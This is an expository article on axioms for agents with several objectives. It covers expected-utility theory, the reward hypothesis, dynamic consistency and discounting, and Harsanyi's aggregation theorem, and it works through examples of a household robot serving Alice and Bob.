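# Axioms for agents with several objectives, and the aggregation rules they allow

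## What it means to combine several objectives in one agent

An artificial agent often has to serve several objectives. An objective is one ranking of possible futures that the agent ought to serve, whether it expresses a goal of the agent's own or the preferences of one person. The agent can follow only one course of action, so it needs an aggregation rule to combine the several rankings into the single ranking on which it acts. Economists studied such rules for committees and whole societies long before anyone needed them for machines. The problem arose again in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns how to act from numerical feedback, because a designer has to write down what the agent should maximise.

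*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives the example of a household robot that works for Alice and her husband Bob. Suppose Alice wants the robot to spend its evenings on the garden, which takes months to show results, while Bob wants a good dinner tonight. The objectives here are different people's preferences, but objectives can also be parts of one goal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) describes an autonomous taxi between an airport and a university that has to balance safety, timeliness and energy use.

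Pitis applies the same axioms to both readings, which are mathematically identical, but the axioms are not equally plausible in each. The taxi's operator can say how many minutes of delay a given energy saving is worth. But Alice and Bob can each report only their own trade-offs, and neither's preferences determine how much her garden counts against his dinner. They may also disagree about what the robot's actions will lead to, and unlike an objective such as punctuality, each of them has a claim to fair treatment.

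An agent with several objectives has to combine them before it plans, because blending the best behaviours for each objective can fail to serve the combined goal. Abel and Ho (2026) show this in *The syntax and semantics of goals* with a rat and three pieces of cheese. Under one goal, the rat should collect a big cheese and a small blue one. Under another, it should collect the same big cheese and a small pink one. The average of the two best paths may run straight to the big cheese, missing both small pieces, whereas a rat with the combined goal would collect both on the way.

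### States, rewards and discounting

The standard model of an agent acting over time is the Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state (the battery is half full, the flower beds are empty, it is six o'clock). The agent takes an action, and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and that action. The agent also receives a numerical reward, which is Markovian if it depends only on the current state and action. For example, a bonus that a robot earns for cooking only if it did not cook yesterday is not Markovian, unless the state records whether it cooked yesterday.

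A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is memoryless if its choices depend only on the current state. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) states that every Markov decision process has at least one optimal policy that is memoryless and does not randomise. So if the best plan for Alice and Bob together requires the robot to remember whose turn it was yesterday, no Markovian reward on the original states can make that plan the only optimal one.

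The return is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

A reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 2 at γ = 0.5. The gap is much wider for a single distant reward, which ten steps away keeps about 35 per cent of its value at γ = 0.9 and about 0.1 per cent at γ = 0.5. If Alice's discount factor is 0.9 and Bob's is 0.5, the present step accounts for a tenth of the value of a steady stream for Alice and half for Bob.

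Pitis sees no reason to assume that the two discount the future in the same way. The parts of a single goal may also differ in how they discount. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues point out in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) that an animal has to respond to pain at once but can put off responding to hunger for hours or even days.

With several objectives, the reward becomes a vector with one number per objective, and each policy has a vector of expected returns. The model doesn't include a rule for ranking these vectors, so it doesn't determine whether a policy worth 8 to Alice and 1 to Bob is better than one worth 5 to Alice and 1.5 to Bob.

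### Lotteries and the expected-utility axioms

A prospect is the uncertain future that results from starting in a given state and following a given policy. A lottery assigns probabilities to outcomes, which may themselves be prospects. For example, a coin toss could decide whether a robot starts in the kitchen or the garden.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1947 that a ranking of lotteries amounts to maximising an expected value if and only if it meets four conditions, called the expected-utility axioms. The examples below are adapted from Bowling and colleagues.

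- Completeness: of any two lotteries, one ranks above the other or they tie. A person who is equally happy with an apple and a banana meets the condition, and a person who has no view on the matter does not.
- Transitivity: if an apple is at least as good as a banana, and a banana at least as good as chocolate, then an apple is at least as good as chocolate.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged. Whoever prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer "apple on heads, chocolate on tails" to "banana on heads, chocolate on tails", however the coin is weighted.
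- Continuity: if a banana ranks between an apple and chocolate, some weighting of the coin makes "apple or chocolate" exactly as good as the banana.

A ranking meets all four conditions if and only if one can give every outcome a number, its utility, such that lotteries rank by their expected utility. Continuity guarantees that a person will find a banana exactly as good as some chance of the apple, with chocolate otherwise. If the apple has a utility of 1 and chocolate 0, that chance is the banana's utility, so a 70 per cent chance means a utility of 0.7.

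The choice of 1 and 0 was arbitrary. Multiplying every utility by 10 and adding 5 gives the apple 15, the banana 12 and chocolate 5, and leaves the ranking of every lottery unchanged. Utility is therefore unique except for its scale and zero point, like temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Other transformations can change how lotteries are ranked. Squaring the original numbers keeps the order apple, banana, chocolate but lowers the banana from 0.7 to 0.49, so a 60 per cent chance of the apple, with an expected utility of 0.6, now ranks above a certain banana instead of below it.

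The free scale is a difficulty for Alice and Bob because her 0.7 and his 0.4 have no common unit. Anyone who adds the two numbers has already decided, perhaps without noticing, how much each person counts.

All four axioms can be disputed. Abel and colleagues doubt that completeness suits every goal, because people may hold that happiness and justice cannot be compared, or that no common scale measures both a walk on the beach and a breakfast. They also cite the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which a natural aversion to risk conflicts with independence. Continuity fails for anyone who treats some outcome as infinitely bad and so would not accept any chance of it, however small.

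We must first decide what the lotteries should be over. Bowling and colleagues rank distributions over finite histories of observations and actions. Pitis prefers to rank prospects, arguing that the independence axiom is doubtful for histories because people often judge a history partly by what might have happened instead.

Psychologists have documented at length that people's behaviour departs from the axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that stating a goal differs from describing the behaviour of whoever pursues it. This reply works when a designer writes the goal down, but it is weaker when developers infer the objectives from people's choices, because the data then include those departures.

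### What a normative axiom does

The axioms here are norms for how a ranking ought to behave, whether or not anyone's choices conform to them. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) contrasts the axiomatic method with the common practice of picking an objective function by rule of thumb, studying its properties and then proposing algorithms for it. The axiomatic method starts from conditions on the preferences and derives which objective functions can satisfy them, and a single condition can rule out a whole family of functions.

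Many people would find it a sensible rule for the robot to maximise Alice's expected return while keeping Bob's expected return at or above zero.

| Plan | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 |
| B | 10 | −1 |
| C | 0 | 1 |

The rule ranks A above B, because B leaves Bob below zero. A fair coin toss between A and C gives Alice 2.5 and Bob 0.5 in expectation, and one between B and C gives Alice 5 and Bob 0. Both mixtures satisfy the proviso, so the rule now ranks the one with B higher. Independence forbids this reversal, because A and B were each mixed with C in the same proportion. Bowling and colleagues give an example of the same form. One can construct the same reversal with a different minimum for Bob, as long as that minimum sometimes excludes a plan that Alice would prefer.

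One may conclude that the rule is defective or that independence is too strong a requirement. The axiom can't settle which conclusion is right, but it does show designers which property they give up by using the rule.

An impossibility theorem proves that no rule can meet a set of demands that each look reasonable alone. Pitis proves one for agents with several objectives. The first two demands are that the combined ranking satisfy the expected-utility axioms and that it be indifferent between two prospects whenever every objective is (Pareto indifference). Together they lead to a weighted sum of the objectives' utilities. The third is that today's ranking of tomorrow's plans equal tomorrow's ranking of them (dynamic consistency). Given two technical conditions, no combined ranking that disregards the past can meet all three demands for objectives whose discount factors may differ. Any rule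 proposed for Alice and Bob must therefore give up at least one of these demands or take the past into account.

### The dispute over scalar reward

Much of the discussion in AI has focused on the narrower question of whether a single number can represent everything an agent should care about. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, from 2004, is that it can, because goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of one numerical signal that the agent receives.

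*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and colleagues, 2021) went further and proposed that intelligence and all its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. On this view, a scalar reward (a single number) can already represent weighted combinations of objectives. Multi-objective learning is therefore a special case, and a solution to the general problem of maximising reward also covers it.

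Vamplew and colleagues reversed the argument. They treat the vector case as the general one, because a scalar is a vector with one entry. Neither appeal to generality settles much, since an agent with a vector reward must still compare vectors in order to act. Vamplew and colleagues accept this when they speak of optimising a measure of utility over the objectives. The disagreement is therefore about which measures are admissible.

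Their main technical objection is that a weighted sum cannot reach every sensible compromise. Suppose three policies give Alice and Bob returns of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). For any positive weights that sum to 1, the even policy scores 4 and at least one of the lopsided policies scores 5 or more, so the weighted sum never selects the even one. But choosing between the lopsided policies with a fair coin gives each person an expected return of 5, which is better than 4. The objection therefore has force only for someone who refuses to count a coin toss as a compromise because it is certain to leave one person with nothing. That is a serious position, and it rejects ranking policies by expected returns.

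Vamplew and colleagues also make an independent argument based on learning. An agent that keeps its objectives separate can learn about all of them, whatever their current weights, and can adapt almost immediately when the weights change. An agent that has observed only the combined number has no basis for adapting this way.

Theoretical work eased the dispute by identifying the conditions under which the hypothesis holds. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) established that some tasks cannot be expressed by any Markovian reward. Bowling and colleagues then proved that, on their reading of the hypothesis, a Markovian reward represents a ranking exactly when the ranking satisfies the four expected-utility axioms and a fifth about the effect of delay. The question became which goals satisfy these five axioms. Abel and colleagues concluded in 2024 that anyone who writes down a Markovian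 reward has accepted all five and should check that their goal fits them.

Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, criticize the reward hypothesis but accept that the five axioms determine whether it holds. They also grant that having several drives does not by itself defeat the hypothesis, since a fixed function can combine them into one number. But they argue that living things violate two of the axioms, completeness and independence. Their case against completeness is that no single scale can rank organisms that evolved in different niches. That argument concerns the products of evolution and has little bearing on a robot that must choose between the garden and the kitchen. Their case against independence is stronger. An animal that gathers food while keeping its risk within a survival budget follows a rule of the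 same form as the one that protected Bob's minimum.

Abel and Ho (2026) treat reward as one of many languages for expressing goals. They list eleven such languages and rate eight as more expressive than Markovian reward. They leave open which axioms goals in general should satisfy.

Practice has changed less. *LEMUR* (2026), a paper on learning several rewards from human feedback, still describes the reward hypothesis as a key premise of the field. It also notes that the standard way of training on human comparisons reduces them to a single score, which can conflate distinct criteria.

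Researchers who do keep the objectives apart work in multi-objective reinforcement learning, where Teoh, Varakantham and Vamplew (2025), in *On Generalization Across Environments in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, describe two main methods. The first is to compute the Pareto set, which contains every policy that no other policy beats on one objective without doing worse on another, and let the user choose from it. This set can grow too large to learn or search, and the user still has to make the choice. Teoh and colleagues call this method "axiomatic", but its only axiom is that the Pareto set is the right answer. The second method is to assume a utility function, most often a weighted sum, that turns the list of returns into one number, which requires knowing the function's form in advance. According to *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*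 (2026), the principal methods for handling several reward functions still combine them into one scalar objective.

The usual definitions also assume, mostly without discussion, that all objectives share one discount factor γ. Teoh and colleagues and *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) both define the returns of a vector reward this way. Alice and Bob would have to agree on a γ before the robot could represent their disagreement. Pitis found that earlier work on merging decision processes made the same assumption without justifying it.

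## When a single objective can be written as discounted reward

If Alice's and Bob's preferences each satisfy the expected-utility axioms and dynamic consistency, then each of them has a reward and a discount factor for every step. The discount factor may vary from step to step, whereas standard reinforcement learning uses a single constant γ. The expected-utility axioms alone assign a number to every prospect, but they don't divide that number into rewards for separate steps. They also don't connect Alice's plans today with the plans she will want tomorrow, which is the connection that dynamic consistency adds.

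### Dynamic consistency

Let aΠ be the plan of taking action a now and following policy Π from the next step on. Let T(s, a) be the probability distribution over next states after taking action a in state s. For any two policies Π and Ω, dynamic consistency requires that

(s, aΠ) ranks above (s, aΩ) if and only if (T(s, a), Π) ranks above (T(s, a), Ω).

Both plans begin with the same action, so they differ only in what follows it. The left side compares the plans before the action, and the right side compares their continuations after it. Bowling and colleagues illustrate a violation with a person who would rather have $110 in 101 days than $100 in 100 days. After 100 days, the person has learned nothing new but takes the $100 instead of waiting one more day for the $110.

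The axiom allows an agent's ranking to change as it learns. Suppose an action leads to sun or rain with equal probability. Gardening is worth 10 in the sun and 0 in the rain, while cooking is worth 4 either way. Gardening is the better continuation while the weather is unknown (5 against 4), but cooking is better once the agent learns that it is raining. This is consistent with the axiom, which compares the rankings just before and just after the action, when the weather is still unknown.

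The axiom as written also assumes that the ranking of prospects doesn't depend on the date or on what happened earlier. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) states this as a separate assumption and notes that typical learning agents satisfy it by design.

### Deriving the reward and the discount factor

Suppose the robot is in the garden (state s) and its next action is to sow seeds (action a). If we fix s and a and vary only what the robot does afterwards, each continuation Π gives two values. V(T(s, a), Π) is the value of Π once the robot has sown, and V(s, aΠ) is the value of the whole plan before it sows.

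Both sets of values rank the continuations, and dynamic consistency makes the two rankings identical. They agree on lotteries too, because a policy may randomise, so a coin toss between two continuations is itself a continuation. Two expected-utility representations of the same ranking can differ only in scale and zero point. One set of values must therefore equal the other multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant:

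V(s, aΠ) = R(s, a) + γ(s, a) · V(T(s, a), Π)

The constant R(s, a) is the reward, and the multiplier γ(s, a) is the discount factor. This is a general form of the Bellman equation, the recursion that most reinforcement learning algorithms rely on. The axioms leave little freedom, as a numerical example shows.

| What the robot does after sowing | Value after sowing | Value before sowing |
|---|---|---|
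| Waters every day | 10 | 12 |
| Never waters | 4 | 6.6 |
| Waters once a week | 6 | 8.4 |

The first two rows determine the discount factor, (12 − 6.6)/(10 − 4) = 0.9, and the reward, 12 − 0.9 × 10 = 3. The last entry in the third row must then be 8.4. After sowing, weekly watering is exactly as good as a one-in-three chance of daily watering and a two-in-three chance of none, since both are worth 6. By dynamic consistency, they must also be equally good before sowing, when the lottery is worth 12/3 + 2 × 6.6/3 = 8.4. The formula gives the same value, 3 + 0.9 × 6.

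Adding 10 to every value would raise the reward from 3 to 4 without changing any ranking or the discount factor, so the reward of 3 isn't something anyone could observe.

Applying the formula at each later step turns the value of a plan into a sum of Markovian rewards, each multiplied by all the discount factors before it. Pitis also shows that if an optimal policy exists, some memoryless policy is optimal too. This result needs one more axiom, horizon continuity, which requires that the value of following Π for n steps and some other policy afterwards approaches the value of following Π for ever as n grows.

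### Discount factors that vary or exceed 1

The derivation allows γ to differ between sowing and cooking. Pitis shows that this matters with an agent that walks forever along a cliff with a high, a middle and a low path. The agent can drop one level at a time but can't climb back. The second column below lists Pitis's utilities, and the third lists the values that result if γ is always 0.9 and the rewards must fit the first five rows.

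| Walk | Utility | Value with γ fixed at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Low path for ever | 100 | 100 |
| Start on middle, drop to low at once | 80 | 80 |
| Start on middle, drop after one step | 70 | 70 |
| Start on high, drop to middle and then low at once | 70 | 70 |
| Start on high, do the same after one step | 60 | 60 |
| High path for ever | 50 | −30 |
| Middle path for ever | 0 | −20 |

The fixed discount factor reverses the order of the last two rows, and so would any other γ below 1. The reward must be 70 − 80γ for a step along the middle path and 60 − 70γ for a step along the high path. The first is larger by 10 − 10γ, so staying on the middle path forever always scores higher. Yet the utilities satisfy every axiom, and with suitable rewards they can all be reproduced by a discount factor of 0.5 for staying high, 0.875 for staying in the middle and 0.9 for everything else.

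A designer who cares only about the best policy can still use a constant γ. For any γ below 1, exactly one reward function keeps the optimal policy optimal and matches the true utility of each first action followed by optimal behaviour. This reward function can misrank only suboptimal policies, but an agent that never finds the optimal policy may therefore choose the worse of two suboptimal ones.

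Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, instead studied infinite streams of consumption without uncertainty. His stationarity postulate concerns a single ranking made at one date. If two streams have the same first period, they must keep their order when that period is removed and the rest moves one period earlier. HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* also lists non-complementarity, under which the ranking of first-period consumption doesn't depend on what follows, and the ranking of what follows doesn't depend on first-period consumption. Boundedness requires a best and a worst stream. With continuity and a condition that consumption makes some difference, these postulates imply impatience for broad classes of streams. If the trade-off between the first two periods is also independent of everything later, the result is a discounted sum with a constant factor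 below 1.

Non-complementarity restricts how the discount factor can vary. Suppose a feast has a reward of 5 and a discount factor of 0.5, and an ordinary meal has a reward of 2 and a discount factor of 0.9. The feast is better if the rest of the stream is worth less than 7.5 and worse if it is worth more. Pitis's axioms allow the ranking to depend on the rest of the stream in this way, but Koopmans's do not. Pitis objects that such independence assumptions suit income or consumption better than sequential decisions in general. For example, someone may want fish tonight because they had meat yesterday.

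The derivation doesn't require γ to be below 1 either. Meyer in 1976 and Epstein in 1983 reached a similar recursion and ruled out larger values by assuming that every conceivable trajectory has a utility within fixed bounds. If γ exceeded 1 for some step, repeating that step enough times before a fixed ending would push the utility past any bound. Pitis replies that some trajectories can't occur, such as a chess game in which a player makes the same opening move forever, and that an agent needs no preferences about them.

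He gives the cliff walker a discount factor γ of 1.2 for staying on the high path, with a reward of 25 per step. But half the time the walker trips and lands on the middle path, where its best plan is worth 80. The value U of trying to stay high then satisfies U = 25 + 1.2 × (0.5U + 0.5 × 80), so U = 182.5. U is finite because the 50 per cent chance of staying up reduces the effective multiplier to 0.6. Horizon continuity still rules out a γ of 1 or more for a step that the agent can repeat for ever with certainty, at least if the agent cares what comes afterwards.

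### Axioms for finished trajectories

One can rank lotteries over finite trajectories (records of what happened) instead of prospects. The expected-utility axioms alone are then enough to define a reward. Bowling and colleagues point out that the reward for each step can be defined as the change it makes to the utility of the history so far. But computing that reward may require remembering the whole history, so a Markovian reward needs a further axiom.

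The simplest candidate is the memorylessness axiom from *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022), which requires that adding the same past to the start of two lotteries not change how they are ranked. By the same argument as before, the utility of a trajectory equals a reward for its first step plus a positive multiplier times the utility of the rest. The multiplier may again vary and may exceed 1. Shakerinava and colleagues later proved that without continuity, the rewards become vectors.

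Their stronger axiom, additivity, requires the multiplier to be 1. It applies to lotteries in which only one branch has a past in front of it, and says that replacing that past in both lotteries doesn't change their order. Take a continuation worth 10 and a step with a reward of 3. A fair coin toss between the continuation and nothing ties with a fair coin toss between nothing and the continuation. Now put the step before the continuation in the first lottery and before nothing in the second. Under additivity, they must still tie. With a multiplier of 0.9, however, the first is worth (3 + 9)/2 = 6 and the second (3 + 10)/2 = 6.5, and only a multiplier of 1 makes them equal.

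A designer can reproduce the effect of discounting through the environment, even though additivity seems to rule discounting out. A 10 per cent chance that the process ends after each step has the same effect on expected totals as a discount factor of 0.9. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh add an even stronger axiom for goals where only the final state matters, as in chess. Under this axiom, each state has a number, and utility is the last state's number minus the first's.

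Under the fifth axiom of Bowling and colleagues, temporal γ-indifference, if A is better than B by some amount, then A after step t must be better than B after step t by γ(t) times that amount. They express this without utilities, by requiring two lotteries to be equally good. If γ(t) = 0.5, a two-thirds chance of A after t and a one-third chance of B right away must be as good as a two-thirds chance of B after t and a one-third chance of A right away.

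| Source | What it ranks | Added condition | Discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitis | Prospects | Dynamic consistency | Any positive number, may vary |
| Pitis | Prospects | Dynamic consistency and horizon continuity | May vary and exceed 1, but must shrink the distant future |
| Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh | Finite trajectories | Memorylessness | Any positive number, may vary |
| Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh | Finite trajectories | Additivity | Always 1 |
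| Bowling and colleagues | Finite histories | Temporal γ-indifference | From 0 to 1, may vary |

Bowling and colleagues prove that their axiom is equivalent to memorylessness if γ may take any positive value, and to additivity if γ is 1. The upper limit of 1 therefore comes from the range they chose for γ, not from memorylessness. Their range is useful because one framework then covers discounted tasks, tasks that end and tasks judged by average reward. But none of the axioms in the table implies the textbook case of a single constant γ below 1, so a designer who uses it is making a further assumption about the objective.

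### Why prospects and trajectories differ

Suppose an autonomous taxi runs a red light, hits nothing and arrives two minutes early. The outcome was better than if it had stopped at the light, but the driving was worse. Pitis argues that, without further assumptions, someone could therefore rank each of two trajectories above the other, so he prefers to rank prospects. The prospect of driving through on red still includes the risk of a crash, which a finished trajectory has already resolved.

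Trajectories are much easier to show to people than prospects, though. A developer can play two recordings and ask which is better, but Pitis concedes that there is no obvious way to collect preferences over prospects.

The discount factor also depends on comparisons the agent never makes. The robot only chooses between plans that start from its current state, but γ relates values in one state to values in the next. In the sowing example, halving the values after sowing to 5, 2 and 3 would leave the robot's choices there unchanged but double γ to 1.8. To rule this out, someone has to rank lotteries over prospects that start in different states, which puts all the values on one scale. Pitis gives this task to the designer, who can set the agent's internal state before it starts and so faces something close to that choice.

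### Tasks that no Markovian reward captures

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* shows that Markov rewards cannot express some tasks of each of three types: sets of acceptable policies, partial orderings of policies and partial orderings of trajectories. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where any of the four directions is acceptable.

The household robot provides a two-state example of the same kind. The state alternates between morning and evening, whatever the robot does. Its owner wants it to garden once and cook once each day, in either order. Let g₁ and c₁ be the rewards for gardening and cooking in the morning, and g₂ and c₂ the rewards for gardening and cooking in the evening.

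| Policy | Acceptable? | Value of one day |
|---|---|---|
| Garden, then cook | Yes | g₁ + γc₂ |
| Cook, then garden | Yes | c₁ + γg₂ |
| Garden twice | No | g₁ + γg₂ |
| Cook twice | No | c₁ + γc₂ |

The values of the two acceptable policies add up to g₁ + c₁ + γ(g₂ + c₂), and so do the values of the two unacceptable ones. The acceptable policies therefore can't both be better than each of the unacceptable ones, whatever the rewards and γ. The owner's preferences violate memorylessness, because cooking in the evening is the better choice after a morning in the garden but the worse one after a morning in the kitchen. Bowling and colleagues trace the corresponding example in the 2021 paper to their fifth axiom.

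They give less weight to another of its counterexamples, in which the acceptable policy differs from an unacceptable one only in what it does in a state the agent never reaches. The two policies lead to identical histories, so a preference between them doesn't reflect any difference in what happens. Pitis has an axiom that excludes such preferences.

The 2021 paper also includes an algorithm that finds a suitable Markovian reward in polynomial time if one exists and reports failure otherwise. Its experiments used random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, no Markovian reward could express some of the sets, and the share that could be expressed fell as the policies in a set became less alike. These shares don't indicate how often a designer will run into the problem, because the sets were random rather than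 sampled from what people want from machines.

Aversion to risk can also require memory. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses 0 or 1. Always choosing 1 gives an average total of 1.5 with a variance of 0.25. If the objective subtracts more than twice the variance from the average, the agent does better to remember what it received and choose the opposite, so that the total is always 1.

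Both problems disappear once the state records the relevant part of the past. If the evening state includes what the robot did in the morning, a reward of 1 for doing the other job is Markovian and expresses the owner's wish exactly. Pitis generalizes this repair by treating two histories as the same state if they end in the same place and lead to the same ranking of all continuations. Given the new state, the ranking never depends on the rest of the past, but there can be infinitely many new states even if the original environment has only a few.

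## Why respecting every objective leads to a weighted sum

Suppose the robot has to rank prospects for Alice and Bob at a single date, so that nothing depends on how rankings change over time. Even if both satisfy the expected-utility axioms, these axioms alone don't connect the robot's ranking to theirs. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that a weak connection is enough. Suppose that each objective and the aggregate satisfy the expected-utility axioms, and that the aggregate is indifferent between two prospects whenever every objective is (Pareto indifference). Then the aggregate value of any prospect p is

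V(p) = c + w₁V₁(p) + w₂V₂(p) + …

where V₁, V₂ and so on are the utilities of the individual objectives, and the constant c and the weights w are fixed numbers.

Pitis, who states the theorem for prospects, points out that the same weights apply in every state and under every policy. The robot therefore can't give Bob a larger weight on evenings when he comes home tired. It can still cook more often on those evenings, but only if dinner then makes a larger difference to Bob's utility.

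### The proof, with three lotteries

Every prospect has a pair of values, one for Alice and one for Bob. If two prospects have the same pair, both people are indifferent between them, so by Pareto indifference they have the same aggregate value. The aggregate value therefore depends only on the pair. For example, if neither Alice nor Bob cares how tidy the kitchen is, the robot can't prefer one evening to another because it leaves the kitchen tidier.

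Now take a lottery that leads to prospect p with probability λ and to prospect q otherwise. Alice's value for the lottery is λ times her value for p plus (1 − λ) times her value for q. The same is true of Bob's value and of the aggregate value, because all three rankings satisfy the expected-utility axioms. If F is the function that turns pairs into aggregate values, then for any two pairs x and y

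F(λx + (1 − λ)y) = λF(x) + (1 − λ)F(y).

A function with this property is affine, meaning it is a constant plus a weighted sum of its inputs. Its graph is flat, because a bend anywhere would make the value of some mixture differ from the same mixture of the values.

With two objectives, three prospects can be enough to determine the plane. Each counts as a lottery with only one possible result.

| Prospect | Alice | Bob | Aggregate |
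|---|---|---|---|
| Rest | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Garden | 10 | 2 | 18 |
| Cook | 2 | 6 | 16 |

The first row gives c = 5. The other two rows require 10w₁ + 2w₂ = 13 and 2w₁ + 6w₂ = 11, so Alice's weight is 1 and Bob's is 1.5.

These numbers determine the aggregate value of everything else. Suppose a salad is worth 6 to Alice and 4 to Bob. Both find it as good as a coin toss between gardening and cooking, which has an aggregate value of (18 + 16)/2 = 17. The salad's aggregate value must therefore also be 17, and the formula gives the same result, 5 + 6 + 1.5 × 4 = 17. A feast worth 12 to Alice and 8 to Bob lies outside the triangle formed by the three pairs, but both find a coin toss between the feast and resting as good as the salad. The feast's aggregate value must be 29, because 29 and the 5 for resting average to 17.

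A designer may want to score the salad 19 instead of 17 because it pleases both people at once. The robot would then have to either prefer the salad to the coin toss, even though Alice and Bob are indifferent between them, or give the toss a value other than the average of its outcomes' values.

Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, prove the theorem with a table like the one above. They remove, one at a time, alternatives whose values are combinations of the other alternatives' values. Whatever values the aggregate assigns to the remaining alternatives, some set of weights fits them. Pareto indifference then determines the aggregate's value for each removed alternative. In their example, everyone's utility for d is their utility for a plus that for b minus that for c. Everyone is therefore indifferent between a coin toss over a and b and a coin toss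 over c and d, so the aggregate must be too. Its value for d must then be its value for a plus that for b minus that for c.

### Where the addition comes from

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a more intuitive argument about dividing fruit between two people, which also works for the household. Suppose for the moment that Alice cares only about the garden and Bob only about dinner. One coin toss gives both of them what they want on heads and neither of them anything on tails. Another gives Alice her garden on heads and Bob his dinner on tails. Each person has an even chance under either toss, so both are indifferent and the aggregate must be too:

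V(both) + V(neither) = V(garden only) + V(dinner only)

If V(neither) is 0, the value of satisfying both is the sum of the values of satisfying each alone.

This is also the easiest step to dispute. One toss leaves Alice and Bob equally well off however the coin lands, while the other always leaves one of them with nothing. Someone who values equality for its own sake may prefer the equal outcomes even though neither Alice nor Bob does. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, counts this as a principled reason to reject Pareto conditions for uncertain prospects. Others, following Peter Diamond, reject independence for the aggregate.

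The argument also assumes that any result for Alice can occur together with any result for Bob, which may be false for one robot with one free evening. Peitler and Schlag write that Harsanyi's original proof contains a mistake, whereas Gustafsson and Kowalczyk describe the gap as an unstated assumption of this kind, which Harsanyi made explicit only in 1992. The theorem still holds because the proof from pairs of values doesn't use the assumption. Without the assumption, however, the weights may not be unique.

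### Negative, zero and positive weights

Pareto indifference applies only when two options are equally good on every objective, so it allows weights of any sign. In *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, Pivato explains what two stronger conditions add.

- Semistrong Pareto: if every objective ranks p at least as high as q, so does the aggregate. The aggregate value is then a weighted sum with no negative weights.
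- Strong Pareto: in addition, if at least one of those objectives ranks p strictly higher, so does the aggregate. The aggregate value is then a weighted sum with only positive weights.

Suppose a hot dinner and a cold one are each worth 4 to Alice, while Bob values the hot one at 4 and the cold one at 2. Ignoring the constant, three sets of weights give these results:

| Weights for Alice and Bob | Hot dinner | Cold dinner | Strongest condition satisfied |
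|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and −0.5 | 2 | 3 | Pareto indifference |
| 1 and 0 | 4 | 4 | Semistrong Pareto |
| 1 and 1.5 | 10 | 7 | Strong Pareto |

The robot with a negative weight serves the cold dinner because Bob likes it less. It still satisfies Pareto indifference, which doesn't apply here because Bob isn't indifferent.

Pitis deliberately adopts only Pareto indifference, which allows this, although most people would want to rule it out. He argues that if everyone except a sociopath is indifferent between two prospects, the aggregate may reasonably rank them in the opposite order to the sociopath. He does exclude weights of zero, through a condition called sensitivity, which requires that for each objective, some change in that objective alone would change the aggregate ranking.

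A negative weight is a crude safeguard, however, because the same weight applies to every prospect. The robot would oppose the sociopath's harmless wishes as well as his cruel ones. If he preferred hot dinners and nobody else cared, for example, the robot would serve him cold ones. A designer who objects only to the malicious part of someone's preferences would do better to remove that part before aggregating.

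### When Pareto indifference holds only approximately

A designer may also violate Pareto indifference slightly. Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, shows that the theorem then still holds approximately. Whenever two prospects have the same value on every objective, their aggregate values differ by at most ε if and only if some weighted sum of the objectives, plus a constant, is within ε/2 of the aggregate value for every prospect. A similar result holds for semistrong Pareto, with nonnegative weights.

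One of Nascimento's examples, based on an earlier one by John Weymark, has two people with directly opposed preferences. Suppose Alice wants music in the evening and Bob wants silence. The robot scores music at 0, silence with the robot in the hall at 0.8, and silence with the robot in the kitchen at 1. Alice and Bob are both indifferent between the two kinds of silence, but the robot's scores for them differ by 0.2, so ε is 0.2. A weighted sum that gives 0.1 to music and 0.9 to either kind of silence differs from the robot's scores by at most 0.1.

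If the hall had a value of 0 instead of 0.8 in the robot's ranking, ε would be 1. The bound would then be trivial, because 1 is the whole range of the aggregate values. So the result is reassuring only if ε is small compared with this range.

### When the weights are unique

Because the scale of each person's utility is arbitrary, a weight has no meaning apart from the scale it multiplies. *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019) points out that the weights can even be absorbed into the utilities, which leaves an unweighted sum. Giving Alice and Bob a weight of 1 each therefore doesn't show that the robot treats them equally.

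Once the scales are fixed, the weights are unique up to a common factor if the objectives have what Pivato calls independent prospects. This means that for each person there are two lotteries such that the person prefers one to the other and everyone else is indifferent between them. The values in the earlier table give such a pair for both Alice and Bob. Alice is indifferent between cooking and a 20 per cent chance of gardening with rest otherwise, since she values both at 2, but Bob values cooking at 6 and the lottery at 0.4. Bob is indifferent between gardening and a one-in-three chance of cooking with rest otherwise, since he values both at 2, but Alice much prefers gardening.

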